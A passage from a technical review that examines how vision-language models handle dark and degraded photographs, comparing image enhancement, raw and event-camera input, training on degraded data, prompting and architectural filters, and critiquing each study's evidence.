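Park and colleagues suspect that enhancement software may be biased towards certain levels of darkness. DarkIR hardly affects accuracy on the noise-free 4-stop pictures, so too much brightening can't be the whole explanation. The absolute strength of the grain may also matter. White has a pixel value of 72 at 4 stops and 15 at 9, so the same relative noise spans nearly five times as many pixel levels in the brighter picture. A network trained to remove faint grain from very dark photographs might treat stronger grain as texture, or remove real detail along with it.

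DarkIR raised accuracy on noisy pictures at 7.5 and 9 stops but lowered it at 2, 4 and 6, and never brought it back to the well-lit level. The revised paper adds three other programs. RetinexFormer and RUAS estimate the light falling on a scene and correct for it. They draw on Retinex theory, which treats a picture as that light multiplied by how much each surface reflects. ZeroDCE learns brightening curves and has no separate step for removing noise. Park and colleagues describe the benefit of enhancement as "severity-dependent" and unstable.

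DarkIR may do less harm at the milder levels with a real camera, because DarkQA's milder pictures are much noisier than real exposures with that much light. The 4-stop results without noise suggest that DarkIR would neither harm nor help a cleaner picture much.

A developer could apply the software only to very dark pictures, since it changes from harmful to helpful between 6 and 7.5 stops. Few phone photographs would be that dark. A rule based on the brightest pixel would fail whenever the frame contained a lamp, so the average or median brightness would be safer.

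### Would simple gain do as well?

DarkQA lacks the most useful control, which is to multiply the dark pixels by a constant and ask the questions again. Multiplication can't fill in details based on what rooms usually look like, as a neural network such as DarkIR might. If it restored accuracy as well as DarkIR does, the dark image must already have contained the information needed to answer the questions, and developers could skip the neural network.

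There are comparisons of this kind for picture quality. They mostly use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how close a repaired picture comes to a well-lit photograph of the same scene:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(largest possible value / typical error)

Zhang, Zou and Fu tested the two halves of their raw correction system separately. They used peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to measure how close the corrected pictures were to the originals on average. At 30 decibels (dB), the typical error is about 8 levels out of 255. On underexposed pictures, adding the half that corrects brightness raised the PSNR from 27.6 to 30.7 dB but slightly lowered a score for matching local structure, from 0.825 to 0.808, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the half that removes noise as well raised the figures to 33.5 dB and 0.950.

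The brightening step can be simple. *Lightweight Low-Light Image Enhancement via Distribution-Normalizing Preprocessing and Depthwise U-Net* (2026) gave a small restoration network the dark picture and two preprocessed versions of it. Plain gamma correction with a standard method of raising local contrast scored best on LPIPS, the learned measure of how different two pictures look. All five preprocessing combinations, including those that used ZeroDCE, came within 0.8 dB of one another.

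Neither study asked a VLM questions, and a picture can closely resemble the original but lack the digit needed to answer a question. Still, the results are a reason to start with the method that takes less computation.

### How much a camera's processing discards

Raw data has more bits than a finished file, but this helps less in the dark than it might seem. At 9 stops of underexposure, and without extra gain, white reaches only level 32 of the 16,384 in a 14-bit raw file, and a mid-grey of 128 reaches level 7. In the finished file, they reach levels 15 and 8 because gamma encoding gives more levels to the shadows. The extra levels in raw data are mostly in bright areas, and the photon noise is the same in both files.

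Processing can also do damage by clipping bright areas. Xu and colleagues analysed two night scenes with illuminated text. They rendered each raw picture with extra brightness, as a camera might, then reversed the steps to see what was lost. The brightest 1% of pixels in the originals had values of at least 0.96 to 0.98 of the maximum, but after the reversal no value was above 0.20. This implies that the rendering had multiplied the light by five, turning everything brighter than a fifth of the maximum pure white. Only 3–6% of the pixels clipped, but they included the lettering that the questions were about.

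In these two scenes, brightening the pictures erased visual evidence. Parts of a street at night can be too dark while others are too bright, so a single brightness setting that reveals the pavement may wash out the shop signs.

Zhang, Zou and Fu compared raw and finished pictures more directly. They photographed 223 still scenes with a Canon camera on a tripod, changing only the exposure time and, at night, the gain. They then trained the same correction network once on the raw files and once on the finished versions.

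| Pictures | PSNR from finished files | PSNR from raw files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 stops underexposed | 29.0 dB | 29.7 dB |
| 1 to 3 stops overexposed | 27.1 dB | 29.4 dB |

Raw data reduced the typical error by about 8% on the dark pictures and 23% on the overexposed ones. The test had only 10 scenes, so the smaller difference is uncertain. The pattern makes sense, because noise enters a dark picture before any processing, so the raw file contains it too, whereas a finished file may clip a highlight that the raw file still holds. If the light saturates the sensor in every colour, software can't recover the original detail and can only fill in something plausible.

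### A model trained on raw-derived pictures

Xu and colleagues built PRISM-VL to test whether VLMs answer better when given sensor data that hasn't been turned into a finished picture. PRISM-VL is a version of Qwen3-VL that receives linear values in XYZ, a standard colour space that doesn't depend on a particular camera. Software has already filled in the missing colours at each pixel, so the input has three channels and fits the existing image encoder, but it hasn't gone through the tone adjustment and 8-bit rounding of an ordinary photograph. The model also receives the exposure time, aperture and ISO setting, both as words in the question and as numbers fed into the later layers of the encoder.

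The models that could write the training questions were better at interpreting finished pictures than raw ones. Xu and colleagues therefore rendered each raw picture at several brightnesses, had a VLM write questions and answers about these versions, and merged the results into one label per raw picture. They call this exposure-bracketed supervision. Filtering reduced about 700,000 candidate examples to 150,000.

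The test has 2,183 questions about photographs kept out of the training set. It focuses on difficult scenes, such as those with low light or high contrast, but also includes ordinary ones. A language model judges whether each answer is right. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Size | Qwen3-VL as released | Trained on the finished pictures | PRISM-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 69.5 | 74.2 | 78.0 |
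| 4B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 80.8 |
| 8B | 78.2 | 78.8 | 82.7 |

PRISM-VL scores 3 to 4 points higher than the equally trained models at every model size. Xu and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the raw-derived input because the training data and base models match.

The paper's breakdown of the 2B model makes this doubtful. The model scores 74.5% with the raw-derived input alone, almost the same as the 74.2% it scores when trained on finished pictures. Adding camera settings raises the score to 75.0%, and adding bracketed labels raises it to 78.0%.

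The estimated benefit of the input depends on which labels the comparison model learned from. If it learned from the bracketed labels, as the phrase "same instruction data" suggests, the input could account for a little over 3 points. If it learned from ordinary labels, the fair comparison is 74.5% against 74.2%, and that 0.3-point difference is well within sampling error for a test of this size. Training one more model on finished pictures, with bracketed labels and camera settings, would isolate the effect of the input.

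The labels had an especially large effect on dark scenes. With the input and camera settings unchanged, bracketed labels raised accuracy on low-light questions from 55.5% to 67.1%, and on high-contrast questions from 76.4% to 79.7%. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, because the benchmark seems to come from the same labelling process, followed by manual correction. A model trained on such labels could therefore also learn what kind of answer the process tends to produce.

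The camera settings matter less. In a separate check on 280 questions, replacing them with zeros reduced the number of correct answers by about three, and swapping them between photographs reduced it by about eight.

The labelling method also weakens the claim that finished pictures lack the evidence. The labelling model received only finished pictures, so any detail it could identify was present in at least one of them. The 8-bit format could therefore hold the answers to questions about those details, but a single rendering cannot suit every part of the scene.

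### Cameras that record changes

An event camera takes no ordinary frames. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, timed to the microsecond, when the brightness reaching it has changed by a set ratio:

|log(brightness now) − log(brightness at the last signal)| ≥ threshold

Because the rule depends on ratios, an edge can trigger the same signals in bright and dim light. Suppose a door reflects half as much light as the wall beside it. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.2, each pixel that the edge crosses sends three signals, whether the room is at 500 lux or 5. Such a sensor has a range of more than 120 dB, or a million to one, which is about 20 stops. In real darkness, random photon arrivals also trigger false signals. If neither the camera nor the scene moves, the sensor records no edges.

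Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming*, added this kind of input to two Qwen models. Software collects the signals into a picture, and the model's usual image encoder processes it alongside the ordinary photograph. A third input, from the image encoder DINOv2, indicates how badly exposed the photograph is. A small network combines all three. During training, it learns to produce vectors close to those that the encoder gives for the well-lit original:

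loss = squared distance between the combined vectors and the well-lit vectors

The researchers drew 2,241 scenes from four existing collections that pair events with photographs. They multiplied the brightness of each photograph by 17 factors, from 0.05 to 20, including 1 for the unchanged version. A multiple-choice answer counts as right only if the model picks every correct option and no wrong one. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over all 17 levels:

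| Task | 3B, photograph only | 3B, with events | 7B, photograph only | 7B, with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 29.9 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 53.1 |
| Counting | 69.7 | 71.1 | 72.7 | 74.7 |

The 7B model gains 8.4 points on multiple choice but only 1.9 on counting. Fine-tuning the language model explains little of this improvement, since the score was already 51.9% before that step. But the small network also received training that the original model did not, and it might have learned to correct dim photographs without using the event data. Repeating the training with a blank event image would show how much the sensor contributes.

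Simply adding events doesn't help. Fine-tuning the 7B model on photographs with the event picture added pixel by pixel lowered its multiple-choice score to 14.9%. Adding the encoder's vectors instead gave 32.2%, still below the score of the model without events.

The averages also combine dark and overexposed pictures, which lose different amounts of information. Multiplying a photograph by 0.05 without adding noise leaves about 14 clean levels per channel, so much of the detail is still in the file. Multiplying it by 20 turns every value above 12 into pure white. Events could supply edges in those white areas that no correction of the photograph can recover. Separate scores for dark and overexposed pictures would show whether the benefit comes mainly from the overexposed ones.

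The simulated darkness probably favours the sensor too. The researchers changed the brightness of the photographs but not of the event recordings, so the events did not get noisier as the photographs got darker.

Like DarkIR, the method slightly disturbs pictures that need little repair. At a factor of 0.75, it lowers the similarity between the 7B model's vectors and those for the well-lit pictures from 0.99 to 0.97, but at 0.05 it raises the similarity from 0.74 to 0.92.

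### What a developer can send

Most developers can't use raw or event data with the models they have. Commercial services generally accept only processed 8-bit images, and an open model needs retraining before it can use other formats. Raw files are also harder to use because of their size. An uncompressed 14-bit file takes 14 bits per pixel, about seven times as much as a high-quality JPEG at 2 bits per pixel.

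New kinds of input also need new data. Xu and colleagues had three collections of raw photographs available, but photographs paired with event recordings are much scarcer, and ordinary phones have no event sensor. Raw files also differ between cameras in their colour filters and noise. Zhang, Zou and Fu applied their Canon-trained network to pictures from a Sony phone sensor without retraining. They found that it corrected the overall brightness and recovered structure, but they show this with example pictures rather than scores.

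An app that controls the camera could also render the raw data twice, once bright enough to show detail in the shadows and once dark enough to make lit signs legible, and send both as ordinary files with the same question. Xu and colleagues used such sets of images to write their labels, but did not test them as input for answering questions. This would add a second image per question but would not require a new sensor or a retrained encoder.

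## Training and prompting models to cope with degraded pictures

Developers can change the model instead of repairing a dark or blurred picture. They can train it on degraded examples, add advice to the prompt, or replace the network that links its image encoder to its language model. A higher score on degraded pictures doesn't prove that the model copes better with degradation, because it may simply have become better at the task. Checking the gain on clean pictures helps to separate the two effects. If both scores rise by the same amount, the model has become better at the task, but degradation still lowers its score by as many points as before.

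### A million questions about degraded rooms

Besides their benchmark of spatial questions, Zhou and colleagues built a training set, SpaceDG, with 971,090 questions about degraded pictures of 584 indoor scenes that don't appear in the benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with one pass through the set. Accuracy rose by 24.1 points on clean pictures and 24.0 on degraded ones, so the gap between them stayed at about 7 points. In low light the gap grew slightly, from 13.0 points to 14.0. InternVL3.5-8B improved similarly, by 24.2 points on clean pictures and 23.8 on degraded ones.

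The researchers also trained a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on clean pictures only, with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | JPEG | Motion blur | Low light | Average of nine degradations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 44.8 | 40.1 | 36.1 | 42.1 |
| Clean pictures | 73.1 | 67.0 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 64.8 |
| Degraded pictures | 73.2 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
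| Degraded pictures, without the group tested | – | 67.4 | 65.2 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

Training on clean pictures accounts for 22.7 of the 24.0 points gained on degraded ones. Training on degraded pictures adds only 1.3 points on average, and 0.9 in low light.

For the last row, the researchers left one group of related degradations out of training at a time, such as low light and overexposure, and tested the model on that group. On average, the model did only as well as the clean-only copy, so the extra 1.3 points seem to come from training on the same kinds of damage as in the test. The researchers conclude that the training generalises to unseen damage because these scores are far above those of the untrained model, but the clean-only copy is a fairer comparison. Training on blur, haze and compression did not help with low light, where the model scored half a point below the clean-only copy.

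The training looks more effective when measured by how much of the benefit of pictures is lost in low light. The original Qwen3-VL-8B scores 33.5% without pictures. Pictures added 15.6 points, and low light removed 13.0 of them, or 83%. If the trained model also scored 33.5% without pictures, it would lose only 35% of the benefit. The true share is probably higher, because a model can learn from a million questions how far beds usually stand from doors, which would raise its score without pictures. Under the same assumption, the copy trained only on clean pictures would lose 37%, so the degraded examples contributed little even to this improvement.

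On degraded pictures, the trained model beats the human participants by 66.1% to 59.5%, and the copy trained only on clean pictures beats them too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models can learn to use visual cues better than people do in such conditions. Practice in estimating distances in metres is a simpler explanation, since it would account for both results.

The training did not harm the model on two other tests, MMSI-Bench (31.1 before, 31.3 after) and MindCube (29.4 before, 37.0 after). Both test spatial reasoning, so they would not show whether the model got worse at reading text or writing captions.

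### Naming the damage in the prompt

Prompting requires far fewer resources than training. Zhou and colleagues added a note to each question that named the degradation and gave its settings. This raised the average scores of five general-purpose models by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The other five models, which had been trained on spatial or robot tasks, gained nothing or lost up to half a point. In low light, the average gain across all ten models was 0.9 points.

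The note may have been hard to use because it gave the settings as program parameters. A model given an exposure range of 0.003 to 0.005 still has to infer how this changes the colour of a sofa. Plain advice, such as a warning that brown objects may look black, might help more.

In a second test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to work out for itself how the picture was damaged, then reason step by step and answer. Its average score fell from 48.8% to 47.0%. Zhou and colleagues do not report the change for each type of degradation. Because the prompt added both diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning, and no version asked for reasoning alone, it is unclear which of the two lowered the score.

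### Training a model to diagnose the damage

*Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to identify the damage in a picture and account for it when reasoning. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 10,000 training questions about everyday photographs. A program damaged each picture with a random selection from 16 faults, including darkness, motion blur, compression and noise. GPT-4o then wrote a four-part chain of reasoning for each picture: the type and severity of the damage, its effect on the content, the reasoning that a clean picture would support, and the conclusion.

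The training had two stages. With a quarter of the data, the model learned to imitate the written chains. With the rest, it wrote several responses to each question, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. One reward was for the diagnosis:

reward for each pair of named and true faults = 1 − |named severity − true severity| if the types match, and −1 if they don't

If a picture's only fault is darkness with a severity of 0.8, naming darkness with a severity of 0.6 scores 0.8, and naming blur scores −1. The printed formula compares every named fault with every true one, so when a picture has several faults, a complete and correct list can score lower than a partial one. For a picture with three faults, a perfect list produces three matches and six mismatches, a total of −3, while naming only one fault correctly scores −1. The released code may avoid this problem.

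The other reward was for length:

length reward = 1 − |length − target length| / target length

The targets were longer for badly damaged pictures. Neither reward checked whether the final answer was right.

On R-Bench, which tests models on damaged pictures, the overall score rose from 0.485 to 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by about 1 point on lightly damaged pictures and by nearly 4 points on moderately and badly damaged ones. On the badly damaged pictures, it rose from 57.3% to 61.0%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 164 questions, so the gain amounts to about six more correct answers.

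Tang and colleagues also say that their model loses markedly less accuracy than all the others as damage increases. Their own results on three other tests contradict this:

| Test | Original model, clean | Robust-R1, clean | Original model, points lost at full damage | Robust-R1, points lost at full damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.6 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| MMStar | 54.7 | 56.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
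| RealWorldQA | 65.2 | 67.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

As with SpaceDG, the model improved about as much on clean pictures as on damaged ones. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost only 1.9 to 2.6 points on these tests, but its starting scores were lower.

Some evidence suggests that the diagnosis itself matters. When Tang and colleagues trained without the reasoning chains, the R-Bench score fell to 0.447, below that of the original model. Without the diagnosis reward it was 0.488, about the same as after the first stage alone. Training may succeed where a prompt fails because the training chains connect each diagnosis to its effects on the objects in question. A prompted model can write "low light" and then reason as it would have anyway. Researchers could test this explanation by training another copy of the model on equally long chains that never mention the damage.

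However, GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote the chains, and it also had the clean picture when it described the effects of the damage. The chains can therefore mention details that the trained model cannot make out, which may teach it to write as if it could. Hawkeye's training labels had the same problem with distant text.

Tang and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged, so their method can only make better use of the information that remains in the encoder's vectors. They give no separate results for darkness or for kinds of damage missing from the training set.

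### One repair network for each kind of damage

*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, describes a method that repairs a model's input without changing the model. The method uses a separate network for each of 18 kinds of damage, including JPEG compression, motion blur and photon noise. Another component corrects errors in the wording of the question. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 5.5% overall and 9% on some tasks.

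Much of this may come from the corrected questions. According to the paper's supplement, three of the five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best when the system corrected the question but left the picture damaged. The other two, Janus-Pro and Idefics2, did best when it also repaired the picture.

After the best network had removed motion blur, the typical error in the repaired pictures was only about 8 levels out of 255. But the researchers trained the networks to minimise the average squared error, which tends to blur uncertain detail, as it does in learned codecs. They also shrank the training pictures to 224×224 pixels. If the models received repaired pictures of that size, the shrinking alone could have removed small details.

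The supplement's results cover the same 18 kinds of damage that the networks trained on, none of which combines darkness with noise. Networks that each specialize in one kind of damage are therefore poorly suited to real night photographs, which can be both dark and noisy.

### Vectors that are closer but less useful

Other methods repair the damage inside the encoder. The compression adaptor, for example, learned to turn a compressed picture into the vectors of its clean version. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, an ICML 2026 paper, warns that vectors can move closer to the clean ones and still end up outside the range the language model has learned to interpret.

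A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose the encoder represents a 3 as (1, 0) and an 8 as (0, 1), and blur has made the two digits indistinguishable and equally likely. Choosing one at random gives an average squared error of 1, while the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favors the midpoint, even though it doesn't represent any digit. The language model has never processed that vector and might produce anything in response.

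The paper addresses this by adding small trainable modules to a frozen encoder. The modules are trained on pairs of clean and degraded pictures, and an extra penalty pushes the corrected vectors to resemble those of real clean pictures. In the example, the penalty would favour (1, 0) or (0, 1) over the midpoint. The language model would then receive a vector typical of clean pictures, but it would still be the wrong one half the time.

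*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports better evidence of tolerance than SpaceDG or Robust-R1. The method trains a model to remove noise from its internal representations of pictures. Under severe noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, this improved scores on all 11 benchmarks for both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and the advantage over ordinary training grew as the damage increased. But with clean pictures, scores fell slightly on one benchmark, MME. The results don't include a separate category for darkness.

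### A filter between the encoder and the language model

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, changed the link between encoder and language model instead. Their system is a vision-language-action model, a relative of the VLM that produces robot movements instead of written answers. They reasoned that the numbers describing an object tend to vary together across a picture's patches, while random noise does not. Their filter measures how strongly each pair of positions in the vectors varies together:

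gate between positions i and j = sigmoid(t · Σ qᵢ · kⱼ), summed over all patches

Here q and k are versions of the encoder's output, t is a learned number, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gates determine how much of each position passes to the language model.

Fu and colleagues say that noise produces gates near zero. But in the printed formula, positions that do not vary together have a sum of zero, and the sigmoid of zero gives a gate of 0.5. Their explanation is therefore less secure than their results, because the threshold that would lower such gates appears in their derivation but not in the filter's formula.

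They trained the model without the damage used in the tests, then tested it on simulated robot tasks with 18 or 19 kinds of damage. The table shows the success rates of their system and VLA-Adapter, the system they modified, at the highest severity, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Pictures | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 97 |
| JPEG | 90 | 91 |
| Motion blur | 13 | 37 |
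| Photon noise | 13 | 55 |
| Reduced contrast | 13 | 64 |
| Average of all kinds | 40 | 67 |

StableVLA's success rate rises by 27 points on damaged pictures but hardly changes on clean ones, so the gain comes from greater tolerance of damage. The gain varies with the task and the type of damage. Under strong motion blur, StableVLA succeeds in 83% of attempts in one set of tasks but only 1% in the set with the longest tasks. Under the strongest JPEG compression, it does worse than VLA-Adapter in three of the four sets.

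The filter can also remove useful detail, so Fu and colleagues kept the ordinary link and added the filter's output to it. In another simulation with clean pictures, the robot completed an average of 1.6 out of 5 tasks with the filter alone, compared with 4.2 with the combined design. A filter adapted for reading small print would probably also remove useful detail.

On a real robot, the success rate fell by an average of 16 points under added noise or blur, oil on the lens and a plastic cover, compared with 36 points for VLA-Adapter. Each success rate per condition comes from only ten attempts, so a single attempt changes it by ten points. Fu and colleagues did not dim the lights. Their results for reduced contrast and photon noise are encouraging for dark pictures, but they tested the two separately. The training also included mild random colour changes, so changes in tone may not have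 been entirely new to the model.

### Training when the evidence is missing

None of these four projects (SpaceDG, Robust-R1, the 18 repair networks and StableVLA) reports separate results for photographs taken in real dark rooms. EgoNight's paired day and night walks through Sofia could provide such a test for models that answer questions. A method that improves tolerance of low light should narrow the gap between the day and night scores, not just raise both.

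No method can recover a digit that the picture no longer contains. Suppose blur has made a 3 and an 8 identical, and 70% of such digits in the training set are 3s. The best strategy is to answer "3" every time, which is right in 70% of cases and wrong for every 8. Training on degraded pictures can therefore raise accuracy by teaching a model to guess better, and the score doesn't show whether a gain came from guessing or from reading the picture more accurately.

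A different scoring rule would discourage such guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If errors carry no penalty, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. If each error loses 4 points, the model should decline to answer whenever its chance of being right is below 80%, as it is for the blurred digit. Neither Robust-R1's rewards nor SpaceDG-Bench's scoring includes such a penalty.

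Developers could add unreadable pictures to the training set with "cannot tell" as the correct answer. The effect also depends on which part of the model they train. Lee and colleagues trained only a small link to a frozen language model, and they warn that behaviour learned in the link acts like an instruction in the prompt and that a stronger prompt can override it. A model that learned to decline unreadable labels this way might start guessing again when a user insists on an answer.
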